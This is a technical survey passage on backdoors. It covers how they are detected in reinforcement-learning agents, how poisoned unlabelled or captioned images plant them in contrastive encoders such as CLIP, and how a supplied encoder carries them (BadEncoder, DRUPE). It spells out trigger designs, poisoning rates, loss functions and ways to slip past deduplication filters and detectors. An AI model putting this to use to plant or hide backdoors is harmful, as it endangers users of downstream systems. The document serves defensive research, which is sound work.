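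Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps. That false alarm rate is a serious problem if triggers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 steps in Pong contained the trigger, PolicyGuard would flag about 75 of them and about 1,000 clean steps, so 93% of its alarms would be false. Requiring several alarms in a row might help, but would delay the response. PolicyGuard doesn't include a response, so the developer has to decide what the agent should do after an alarm.

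Guo and Huang also tried an adaptive attack on two of the two-player games. The attacker chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones that their variance matched that of clean steps, then trained the agent to take them after the trigger. The agent didn't learn the backdoor at poisoning rates up to 40%. Above that, the attack began to work, but the agent's normal win rate fell and the variance rose well above clean levels. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of adaptation, in which the attacker changes the harmful actions and leaves the trigger conspicuous.

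The table compares the three detectors. The last column comes from different games and counts different things, so it doesn't rank them.

| Detector | What the defender must see | Clean data | Attacks tested | Detection and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural activations | The network's internal values | 10,000 episodes | One lava-shaped trigger | 92% of episodes, 3% false alarms |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | 1,000 episodes | TrojDRL, BACKDOORL, MARNet, bounded rewards, sequential triggers | 88% to 92% of episodes in two-player games, 1% false alarms |
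| PolicyGuard | Observations and actions | 20,000 episodes | TrojDRL, BACKDOORL, hard-coded backdoors, Q-Incept | 75% to 80% of steps under Q-Incept, 10% false alarms |

The main tests of these detectors don't include SleeperNets, Daze or InfrectroRL.

### Newer attacks against these defenses

In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept against projection on Q\*bert. When the trigger was an ordinary patch in the corner of the screen, the defender could cut attack success to 18% by keeping the right number of directions, and the agent still played well. But projection left a visible smudge of the patch, much as it turned the speedometer trigger $(2, 0, 0)$ into $(1, 1, 0)$.

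An adaptive attacker can run the same projection on their own clean observations, see what the patch turns into, and train the agent to respond to the projected patch. When the attacker later shows the agent the original patch, the defense converts it into the real trigger. Rathbun and colleagues found no setting of the defense that both blocked this attack and let the agent play well. Their result shows that an attacker who knows the defense can easily violate its central assumption. It doesn't contradict Bharti and colleagues' theorem, since the projected patch lies inside the safe subspace.

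Rathbun and colleagues say they have shown the shortcomings of universal defenses, including BIRD, but this experiment tests only projection. BIRD's 64% recovery in the *BehaviorGuard* test with bounded rewards is better evidence about BIRD.

BIRD and SHINE both fail against InfrectroRL. Vyas and colleagues backdoored policies with TrojDRL or InfrectroRL, then ran both defenses on them. The table shows the average score after each defense. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

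| Game | TrojDRL after BIRD | InfrectroRL after BIRD | TrojDRL after SHINE | InfrectroRL after SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 | 330 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 264 | 545 | 190 |

BIRD probably fails because its search depends on a value network trained on false rewards, and InfrectroRL doesn't use false rewards. SHINE's failure is harder to explain, because it retrains the policy where the trigger appears and the target action reduces reward. Its good results against TrojDRL here also conflict with those of Chen, Chin and colleagues, who couldn't reproduce its improvements on Atari.

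Vyas and colleagues recommend monitoring neuron activations instead, but they didn't test this against InfrectroRL. The LavaWorld detector might have trouble detecting this attack, because it counts the neurons that behave unusually and InfrectroRL sends its signal through a single neuron in each layer. BehaviorGuard might do better if the target action is one the agent rarely takes.

A tampered simulator creates a more basic problem, because every defense in this section starts from clean data. Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, adds the trigger to about 1% of steps. If the developer has no other simulator, the calibration data contain the trigger too. PolicyGuard's 20,000 episodes would include up to 40,000 triggered steps, enough to train the model to treat the backdoored behaviour as normal. The projection method is also at risk. When Uddin and colleagues estimated the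 safe subspace from data in which 10% of observations were triggered, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to 0% in the test where triggers altered the policy's own measurements. The activation detector might be less affected, because its percentile ranges exclude the most extreme 2% of values at each end.

SHINE's retraining would strengthen the backdoor if done in the tampered simulator, because Daze punishes the agent for ignoring the trigger. A developer could instead collect clean data from the physical robot. Recording a few thousand observations for projection would be easy, but 20,000 episodes of 200 steps would take more than 100 hours even at ten steps per second.

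## How can unlabelled training data plant a backdoor in an encoder?

An attacker who can only contribute unlabelled images must arrange them so that ordinary contrastive training associates the trigger with the target class. A downstream classifier will then assign images containing the trigger to the target class, even if its own training data are clean and correctly labelled.

### What the loss does with a trigger

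Suppose an attacker posts a photograph with a dog on the left and a small coloured square, the trigger, on the right. Random cropping will sometimes produce one view that shows only the dog and another that shows only the square. Both come from the same photograph, so the InfoNCE loss treats them as a positive pair. With a single negative, the slope of the loss with respect to the positive pair's similarity $s^+$ is

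$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s^+} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}, \qquad p = \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau}},$$

where $s^-$ is the negative pair's similarity and $\tau$ is the temperature. Two views of a dog might already have a similarity of 0.9, against 0.1 for the negative pair. At $\tau = 0.5$, this gives $p = 0.83$ and a slope of −0.34. The dog and the square start out no more alike than two unrelated pictures, so their similarity is also 0.1, $p$ is 0.5 and the slope is −1. Training therefore pulls the square toward the dog about three times as hard as it pulls two views of the dog together.

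More often, both views contain the trigger and parts of the dog. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, analyse this case. They assume that the embedding of a stamped image is a mixture, $(1-\alpha)\,d + \alpha\,q$, where $d$ is the embedding of the clean dog picture and $q$ that of the trigger. The similarity of two views of the stamped image is then

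$$(1-\alpha)^2\, d\cdot d' + \alpha^2\, q\cdot q' + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(d\cdot q' + q\cdot d'\right),$$

where $d'$ and $q'$ are the corresponding embeddings for the second view. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the dog's similarity to itself has a weight of 0.49, the trigger's similarity to itself 0.09, and the two terms that compare the dog with the trigger 0.21 each. Training can raise the total by raising those last two terms, which links the trigger to dogs. Li and colleagues call this symmetric alignment in their later comparison with supervised attacks.

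The formula shows how training could link the trigger to dogs, but it does not guarantee that it will. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings. If both views contain the same mixture of dog and trigger, their embeddings already point in exactly the same direction, even if the encoder represents dogs and the trigger as unrelated.

### False captions

Image-text training makes the attack much easier, because the attacker can write false captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models of the CLIP type as follows:

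1. They picked a target class, such as "basketball", and collected captions from the training data that contain the word.
2. They stamped a small checkerboard patch on unrelated photographs.
3. They paired each stamped photograph with one of the captions and added the pairs to the training data.

A caption is still weaker than a label, because training can make a false pair match by moving the image's embedding toward the caption's or the caption's toward the image's, and only the first plants a backdoor in the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, since it is simpler for the model to change how it represents one patch than how it represents hundreds of sentences.

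The experiment used Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web, as training data. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time when the model classified images by comparing them with written class names. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. Two unrelated images normally had a similarity of about 0.1 in the model's embedding, and adding the trigger patch to both raised it to 0.78.

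They also tried to make the model misclassify one particular photograph, without a trigger. This succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs out of 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 poisoned pairs out of 15 million.

Larger datasets and larger models gave little protection. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million, which suggests that the number of poisoned pairs can matter more than their share of the dataset. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. These tests used far less data than CLIP, whose training set is over 100 times larger than Conceptual Captions.

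Carlini and Terzis found that a downstream classifier trained on an encoder's embeddings could be unaffected by the backdoor even when the encoder itself misclassified triggered images by comparing them with class names. This doesn't fit the usual account of how an encoder passes on its backdoor, and they did not explain it.

### A patch on the target class

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues attacked encoders that train on images alone (*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, 2021). They pasted a patch at a random position on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. This altered about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They then trained encoders with several methods, including MoCo v2 and BYOL. MoCo v2 resembles SimCLR but takes its negatives from a queue of recent images. BYOL has no negatives and trains one network to predict another's embedding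 of the second view.

They then added the patch to all 5,000 test images and counted how many the downstream classifier misclassified as the target class. The count averaged 461 for MoCo v2 and 1,442 for BYOL across ten target classes. About 4,950 of the test images belong to other classes, so the attack success rates were roughly 9% and 29%. Clean accuracy was 50.1% for MoCo v2 and 61.6% for BYOL, compared with 49.9% and 60.0% without the attack. The success rate varied greatly with the choice of class and patch. With BYOL, it was about 6% for "vacuum cleaner" and 74% for "gas mask".

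Saha and colleagues concluded that the trigger patch has to be in both views of a poisoned image for the attack to work. When they added the patch to one view and left the other clean, the number of false positives with MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52, not far above the 23 of a clean encoder. In their explanation, the patch always looks the same, so the encoder easily learns to detect it, and because it appears only with the target class, the encoder treats it as part of that class's usual surroundings.

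Several later attacks nevertheless succeed by putting the trigger in one view and the target object in the other. The two findings are probably compatible. In the test by Saha and colleagues, the view with the patch usually also showed the dog, so the encoder could match the two views by the dog and ignore the patch. The encoder can't do this when the view with the trigger doesn't show the target object.

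### Triggers that survive cropping

Random cropping is one reason the patch attack was weak. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, with 1% of the data poisoned. It succeeded 33% to 53% of the time when the patch was at random positions. When the patch was always in the lower right corner, the success rate was 11%, about the same as guessing, because most crops cut the corner off. A corner patch worked for Carlini and Terzis, whose training compared each image with its caption instead of another crop of the same image.

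Li and colleagues' CTRL attack spreads the trigger over the whole image. The attacker converts the image into a sum of regular wave patterns of different frequencies, strengthens a few of them in the colour channels and converts the result back. People are less sensitive to small changes in colour than in brightness, so the trigger is practically invisible. It also repeats across the image, so almost any crop contains some of it. The attacker can use a faint trigger in the poisoned images and a stronger one later to activate the backdoor.

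Li and colleagues highlight a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, but in their main comparison, with 1% of the data poisoned, the rates were 85% with SimCLR, 75% with SimSiam (another method without negatives) and 62% with BYOL. Clean accuracy was 80% to 82%. On ImageNet-100, with the photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, success was only 20% to 39% and clean accuracy was 40% to 46%.

The trigger can also lower accuracy when the downstream task has different classes from the training data. An encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then used to classify CIFAR-10 was 55.7% accurate on clean images and 20.5% accurate on images with the trigger.

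### Putting the object and the trigger in separate crops

CTRL is designed to survive cropping, but an attacker can also use cropping to create the false pair. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) introduced this idea in an attack that isn't a backdoor. The attacker chooses one picture, such as a photograph of a certain stop sign, and joins it side by side with a picture from the target class, such as a speed-limit sign. Random crops often take one view from each half, so training gives the two pictures similar embeddings. The downstream classifier then misreads the unaltered picture of the stop sign. Because there is no trigger, the attack works only on the picture chosen before training.

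Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, trained encoders on it with SimCLR, and built downstream classifiers for three other tasks. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials on STL10 (a set of everyday objects and animals), 90% on face mask detection and 50% on satellite images. Clean accuracy on STL10 was 71.5%, compared with 71.8% without the attack. Success also depended on how accurately the classifier identified the target class. The success rate was only 11% when the target was "dog", which the classifier identified correctly less than half the time.

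CorruptEncoder, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, turns this into a backdoor. The attacker cuts an object of the target class out of a reference image, pastes it onto an unrelated background and places the trigger beside it. The aim is to maximise the probability that one crop shows only the object and the other shows the whole trigger without the object:

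$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds,$$

where $s$ is the side length of the crops, $S$ is the largest possible side length, $p_1$ is the probability that a crop lies inside the object, and $p_2$ is the probability that a crop contains the trigger but none of the object. Zhang and colleagues prove that the object should be in a corner of the picture and the trigger in the centre of the remaining space. They find numerically that the background should be about twice as wide as the object if the two are side by side.

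For example, a poisoned picture might be 2 units wide and 1 unit high, with a dog filling the left half and a trigger 0.2 units wide in the middle of the right half. For crops with sides of 0.5, $p_1$ is 1/3 and $p_2$ is 0.12, so the product is 4%. Since either view can be the one with the dog, about 8% of pairs link the dog to the trigger. Over 300 passes through the data, each poisoned picture produces about 24 such pairs. If the trigger were in the far corner instead, practically no crop of this size would contain all of it.

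Zhang and colleagues added 650 poisoned images, made using only three reference objects, to ImageNet-100 (0.5% of the data) and trained encoders with MoCo v2. The attack's success rate was 96.2% when the downstream task used the same 100 classes, 89.9% on 100 other ImageNet classes, 72.1% on pet breeds and 89% on flowers. In all four tasks, clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of a clean encoder's. On the original classes, for example, it was 69.6% against 69.3%.

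In the same tests, the patch attack by Saha and colleagues reached 5.5% on the original classes and CTRL reached 28.8%, though both had 650 reference images. A version of PoisonedEncoder with a trigger reached 76.7%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from joining two pictures, and the rest from choosing the layout. Zhang and colleagues also argue that if the object always appears on its original background, training may link the trigger to the background instead of the object.

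CorruptEncoder takes its reference objects from a particular downstream task and works only if the downstream classifier recognises them correctly. An extended version therefore adds pictures that join a reference image to other images of the same class, which pulls the reference object closer to the rest of its class. Adding five of these pictures raised the success rate on the other ImageNet classes from 89.9% to 97.8%.

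### Training the trigger against a simulated victim

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, identify another weakness of fixed triggers. Contrastive training pushes the embeddings of different images apart, even when the images share a trigger. This makes it harder to cluster all triggered images near the target class.

In their attack, BLTO, the attacker trains a generator, a network $g_\psi$ that makes a faint change to each image, and tests it against a simulated victim:

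1. The generator adds its current trigger to images of the target class.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate encoder $f_\theta$ on clean images mixed with these.
3. The attacker updates the generator so that triggered images of any class move closer to the target class in the surrogate's embedding.
4. The process repeats, and the attacker regularly restarts the surrogate from scratch so that the search doesn't get stuck.

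Formally, the generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S\left(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\right)\right],$$

where $S$ measures similarity, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations and $x_r$ is an image from the target class. The condition is that $\theta$ results from contrastive training on the poisoned data. A trigger that augmentation destroys, or that the surrogate learns to spread apart, scores badly and the search discards it.

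Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of ImageNet-100, changing each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time with SimCLR, 99.8% with BYOL and 98.6% with SimSiam. Accuracy on clean images was 71.3%, 77.7% and 74.0%, within 0.3 points of an encoder trained on unpoisoned data. They trained the trigger on a simulated victim that used SimSiam, but it also worked with SimCLR and BYOL.

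Some of this success may not come from poisoning. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested BLTO's trigger on clean CIFAR-10 encoders, and it already worked 80–90% of the time. The generator had apparently learned to draw faint features of the target class, which makes the trigger largely a universal adversarial perturbation. After correcting for this, BLTO's success rate fell from about 99% to 9–18% on CIFAR-10, and from 32–78% to 23–47% on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues report a rate of only 10%, which is chance level, for clean CIFAR-10 encoders. The two findings conflict, unless Sun and colleagues used a different trigger for that measurement.

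### Suppressing the rest of the picture

Chen and colleagues' own attack, Noisy Alignment, addresses the problem that an image's original content may dominate its embedding even after the attacker adds the trigger. A photograph of a panda with a trigger on it, for example, still mostly shows a panda. The encoder therefore has to learn to ignore everything else in the image when the trigger is present.

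Let $u$ be the embedding of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the embedding of the panda with the trigger. Chen and colleagues split $v$ into a part of length $a$ along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}.$$

If $a = 0.6$ and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises the similarity to 0.83 without changing $a$. Earlier attacks focus on increasing $a$, while Chen and colleagues also try to shrink the remainder.

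An attacker can plant a backdoor with composite images like those in PoisonedEncoder. One half of each image is a reference image from the target class, and the other half is a random photograph with the trigger in the middle. CorruptEncoder places its trigger on plain background scenery, but this attack places it on many different objects. If the target class is dogs, the encoder is trained to match a crop of a panda, a tree or a bus to a crop of a dog, and the trigger is the only thing the random photographs have in common.

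With 0.5% of ImageNet-100 poisoned, the attack's success rate was 97.1% with SimSiam, 84.8% with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL and 64.8% with SimCLR. Clean accuracy was 66.5%, 68.3%, 79.2% and 70.1% respectively, which Chen and colleagues describe as comparable to clean encoders. When they let the attacker choose the pairs directly during training, the success rate was 96% to 98.5% with all four methods, so random cropping still reduces the attack's success.

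The same idea improves the attack on image-text training. Chen and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 50,000 pairs and added false captions to 250 stamped images. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when the stamped images showed the target class, and 100% of the time when they showed unrelated things.

### Different teams, different success rates

Each of these attacks outperformed its predecessors in its inventors' own tests, but the results look much less certain when other teams repeat the tests. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) re-ran all six attacks on image encoders under the same conditions. They wanted to know whether a dataset's owner could plant a backdoor in it as a watermark, to prove later that someone had trained on the data.

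They first poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class, and trained encoders with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam:

- BLTO succeeded 91% to 93% of the time, and Noisy Alignment at least 88%, with all four methods.
- CTRL reached 98% with SimCLR and 93% with SimSiam, but about 66% with BYOL and only chance level with MoCo v2.
- The patch attack reached between 13% and 39%.
- PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder never rose above chance.

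On ImageNet-100, the patch attack and CTRL almost completely failed. BLTO's success rate fell by about ten percentage points and fluctuated during training, while Noisy Alignment's stayed close to 100% with three training methods and reached about 85% with MoCo v2. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of a clean encoder's. The main exception was the patch attack with SimSiam, which reduced clean accuracy from 43.3% to 39.1%.

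PoisonedEncoder's failure means little, since Liu and colleagues designed it to target chosen pictures, not to respond to a trigger. CorruptEncoder's failure is more surprising. Dai and colleagues attribute it to the thousands of clean pictures of trucks, the target class, in the training data, which interfere with the false link. But Zhang and colleagues reached 96.2% on ImageNet-100 with the target class included. The small images may be a better explanation, because a 32 × 32 picture has little room for an object, a trigger and a gap between them. Dai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, because they left CorruptEncoder out of their ImageNet-100 tests.

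The table shows how much success rates on ImageNet-100 vary between teams. Results are for MoCo v2 unless noted otherwise, and a dash means the team reports no result.

| Attack | Inventors' result | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on target class | 9% | 5.5% | 50.9% | Near chance |
| CTRL | 20% to 39% (other methods) | 28.8% | 1.1% | Near chance |
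| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 96.2% | 55.1% (extended version) | – |
| BLTO | 96% to 99.8% (other methods) | – | 45.1% | Roughly 80% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | – | 84.8% | About 85% |

Only Noisy Alignment gives nearly the same figure in two independent tests. The choice of target class probably explains part of the variation elsewhere, because Saha and colleagues' results ranged from 6% to 74% across ten classes with the same training method. Chen and colleagues also rescaled the embeddings before training the downstream classifier. Their CIFAR-10 results are hard to compare with others because they describe 2,500 poisoned images as 0.5% of the dataset, when 2,500 is 5% of its 50,000 images.

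Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary supervised classifiers on the images from the patch attack, with correct labels. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 24.8% of the time against the supervised classifier, compared with 34% to 70% for the four contrastive methods. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded more often against the supervised classifier (80.9%) than against the encoders (40% to 69%). The lack of labels therefore doesn't fully explain why the early patch attack was weak, because an attacker who can't falsify labels has a harder task in supervised training too.

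Poisoning can change an encoder even when the attack's success rate is low. Dai and colleagues measured how much adding the trigger to images raised their average similarity. After the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the increase was 0.157, compared with 0.043 or less for encoders trained on three other datasets. The encoder had learned to group images with the patch together, even though it usually didn't place them with the trucks. This was enough to serve as a watermark on CIFAR-10, but the patch left no usable signal on ImageNet-100.

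### Getting poisoned images into web-scale data

All these researchers put the poisoned images into the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to post them online and wait for someone to collect them. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a defense for image-text models, cites earlier work as showing that poisoning web-scale datasets such as Conceptual Captions is practical. It still assumes that its own copy, downloaded in January 2022, was clean.

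Human review is unlikely to stop an attacker. Saha and colleagues cite SEER, an encoder trained on a billion random Instagram images that they are sure nobody inspected. Developers do filter such data automatically, for example to remove duplicates, but Carlini and Terzis point out that these filters remove noise and aren't designed to stop someone who is trying to evade them. An attacker can get past duplicate removal by varying each copy slightly.

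The number of images an attacker must poison is a more serious obstacle. A rate of 0.01%, which was enough for captioned images, would mean poisoning 40,000 pairs in a dataset the size of CLIP's. A rate of 0.5%, typical for attacks on images alone, would mean poisoning 5 million images in a dataset the size of SEER's. Far fewer might be enough if the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the dataset, as Carlini and Terzis found for captioned datasets of up to 3 million pairs.

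For images alone, the evidence suggests that poisoning is less effective on larger datasets. Saha and colleagues poisoned all the images of one dog breed in the full ImageNet, about 1,300 of 1.3 million. Only 1,013 of roughly 50,000 triggered test images, or 2%, were classified as that breed, though many others were classified as similar breeds. On ImageNet-100, half as many poisoned images had produced a rate of 9%. The newer attacks might do better on the full ImageNet, but their main tests used ImageNet-100 or smaller datasets.

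Noisy Alignment, the most robust attack, is also the easiest to see. Dai and colleagues scored how closely poisoned images resemble the originals, with 1 meaning identical. On ImageNet-100, CTRL scored 0.99 and BLTO 0.83. Noisy Alignment scored 0.22 because each of its poisoned images consists of two photographs joined together. A person would notice this but might not be suspicious, since Liu and colleagues found similar side-by-side pictures in an ordinary web search.

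### Cropping the two views closer together

CorruptEncoder works only if one cropped view of an image shows the object and the other shows the trigger. Zhang and colleagues propose a countermeasure, localized cropping, that makes this unlikely. The developer crops the first view at random, enlarges that region by 20%, and crops the second view from inside the enlarged region. The two views then tend to show the same part of the image, so both contain the object, both contain the trigger, or both contain neither.

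The table shows results on the 100 other ImageNet classes, with encoders trained with MoCo v2. The accuracy figures are for encoders trained on clean data.

| Cropping | Clean accuracy | CorruptEncoder's success | Extended version's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random cropping | 60.8% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| Localized cropping | 56.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| No random cropping | 32.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

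Localized cropping stops both versions of the attack, but it lowers accuracy by 4.6 percentage points whether or not the data is poisoned. Accuracy falls because the encoder learns what belongs together by matching distant parts of a picture, such as a dog's head and its tail, and localized cropping removes many of these pairs. Enlarging the region by more than 20% makes the defense less effective.

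Chen and colleagues tried a cruder restriction against Noisy Alignment, requiring every crop to cover at least 80% of the image. This cut the attack's success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%, but also cut clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%. Localized cropping might stop Noisy Alignment with less loss of accuracy, since that attack depends on the same kind of pair. It would probably do little against CTRL or BLTO, because their triggers cover the whole image, so two neighbouring crops of a poisoned dog image still contain both the dog and the trigger.

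## What can an attacker do who trains the encoder?

An attacker who supplies the finished encoder can write the link between the trigger and the target class directly into the weights, while one who only contributes images relies on the victim's training to create that link. BadEncoder, by Jia and colleagues, was the first attack on self-supervised learning in which the attacker supplies the encoder, and most later attacks of this kind build on its loss function.

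The attacker starts from a clean encoder, their own or a downloaded one, and needs two sets of images. One, the shadow dataset, is a large set of unlabelled images to which the attacker adds the trigger. The other, the reference inputs, consists of one or more pictures of the target class, such as a photo of a traffic sign from the internet. The attacker never sees the customer's data or classifier.

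### How BadEncoder works

Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $f'$ the backdoored one, $x$ an image from the shadow dataset, $x \oplus e$ the same image with the trigger, and $r$ the reference image. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the three terms of the loss are

$$L_0 = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[s(f'(x \oplus e), f'(r))\right], \quad L_1 = -s(f'(r), f(r)), \quad L_2 = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[s(f'(x), f(x))\right].$$

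- $L_0$ pulls triggered images toward the reference image.
- $L_1$ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it.
- $L_2$ keeps all other clean images where they were.

The attacker minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$ by gradient descent, starting from the clean encoder's weights. Jia and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1.

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers per image, and a customer uses it to tell stop signs from priority signs. The clean encoder places a certain stop sign at (0.28, 0.96) and the attacker's reference image, a priority sign, at (0.96, 0.28). Adding the trigger moves the stop sign only slightly, to (0.352, 0.936). These vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity between the triggered stop sign and the reference is 0.352 × 0.96 + 0.936 × 0.28 = 0.60.

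The attacker trains the encoder until it places the triggered stop sign at (0.936, 0.352), which raises the similarity to 0.997. The clean images stay where they were. The customer then trains a classifier on clean, correctly labelled signs, and it learns to call an image a priority sign if the first number is larger than the second. The classifier gets the stop sign right without the trigger and calls it a priority sign with the trigger, although the attacker tampered with neither the customer's data nor the classifier's training.

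The example also shows why $L_0$ isn't enough. The encoder could satisfy it by moving the reference image to (0.352, 0.936), among the stop signs, and the classifier would then correctly label the triggered image a stop sign. $L_1$ penalises this, because the reference's similarity to its old position would fall from 1 to 0.6. $L_2$ rules out placing every image at (0.96, 0.28), which would satisfy $L_0$ and $L_1$ perfectly but leave the classifier unable to tell images apart.

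Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn from an attack that otherwise succeeded 99.7% of the time. Without $L_0$, the success rate was 9.5%, about the same as with a clean encoder. Without $L_1$, it was 59%. Without $L_2$, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, and attack success fell to 9% because the classifier misclassified the reference image.

### Results on small and public encoders

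Jia and colleagues trained encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and planted backdoors in them. They also attacked OpenAI's CLIP and an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet. The downstream tasks were STL10 (everyday objects and animals), GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner.

| Encoder | Task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success, clean encoder | Attack success, backdoored |
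|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 76.1% | 76.2% | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.8% | 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 58.5% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | STL10 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 10.2% | 99.99% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | GTSRB | 76.5% | 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.9% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | STL10 | 97.1% | 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | GTSRB | 82.4% | 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
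| CLIP, written class names | STL10 | 94.6% | 92.8% | 10.1% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, written class names | GTSRB | 29.8% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |

The SVHN result looks slightly better than it is, because the target digit, 1, is the most common and the clean classifier already chose it for 37.5% of triggered images. Accuracy on SVHN also rose by about 11 points. Jia and colleagues suspect the extra training gave the encoder better features for these cluttered images.

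The attacker doesn't need the original training data. For CLIP, Jia and colleagues used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 as the shadow dataset. When they attacked the CIFAR-10 encoder with 10,000 photographs of food, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time on STL10, 93% on GTSRB and 85% on SVHN. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. When they used a differently coloured square for each of three target classes, all three attacks succeeded at least 99.7% of the time.

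### When a classifier inherits the backdoor

These high success rates depend on conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control. The downstream task has to include the target class. Otherwise, triggered images get whichever label covers their region of the embedding space, and the attacker can't choose that label.

This also limits what a customer can learn by testing their own classifier. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor aimed at the digit 1 in an encoder and ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on it. Neural Cleanse flags scores above 2, so it caught the SVHN classifier (2.18) but not the ones for STL10 (1.23) and GTSRB (1.49). It can miss the backdoor even when the classifier performs the task the attacker targeted, since Jia and colleagues' own SVHN classifier scored only 1.34.

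The classifier also has to recognise the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks on STL10:

| Reference image | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 99.7% |
| Truck 1 | 11.6% |
| Truck 2 | 0.2% |
| All three together | 99.2% |

The classifier misread trucks 1 and 2, so it gave triggered images the wrong label too. In the two-number example, this would happen if the reference sign were at (0.6, 0.8), on the stop sign side of the boundary. The results in the previous table come from reference images that the classifier recognised, so they show what happens when the attacker chooses well. An attacker who can't test the customer's classifier can use several reference images, and in this test one good image was enough.

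Finally, the attack depends on the customer leaving the encoder mostly unchanged. Tao, Wang and colleagues found in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* that their attack's success on STL10 fell from 96.7% to 48.6% when the customer trained the encoder and classifier together on the downstream data. They consider this kind of training unlikely for large encoders because of its cost. There is also no downstream training when CLIP compares images with written class names.

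### Spreading out the triggered images

BadEncoder pulls every triggered image toward the same few references, so the triggered images form a conspicuous cluster. Tao and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.99 between triggered images in a backdoored encoder, compared with 0.27 between clean images. The cluster lay far outside the region of clean images. DECREE, which scans for a small patch that makes embeddings alike, identified all ten of their BadEncoder models.

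Their own attack, DRUPE (2024), spreads the triggered images across the target class. In the earlier example, they would be scattered among the priority signs instead of crowding around (0.96, 0.28). The attacker doesn't have the customer's pictures of priority signs, so DRUPE estimates the region they cover:

1. It makes 50 variations of each reference image by cropping it and changing its colours.
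2. It keeps these variations close to their positions in the clean encoder, and pushes apart those that come from different references.
3. It pulls each triggered image toward the nearest variation, while pushing triggered images away from one another.

Another loss term in DRUPE reduces the distance between the embeddings of triggered images as a group and those of clean images as a group. The encoder could lower this distance by squeezing all embeddings together, which would damage its normal performance. The term therefore divides the distance by the spread of the clean embeddings, so squeezing all embeddings together does not lower it.

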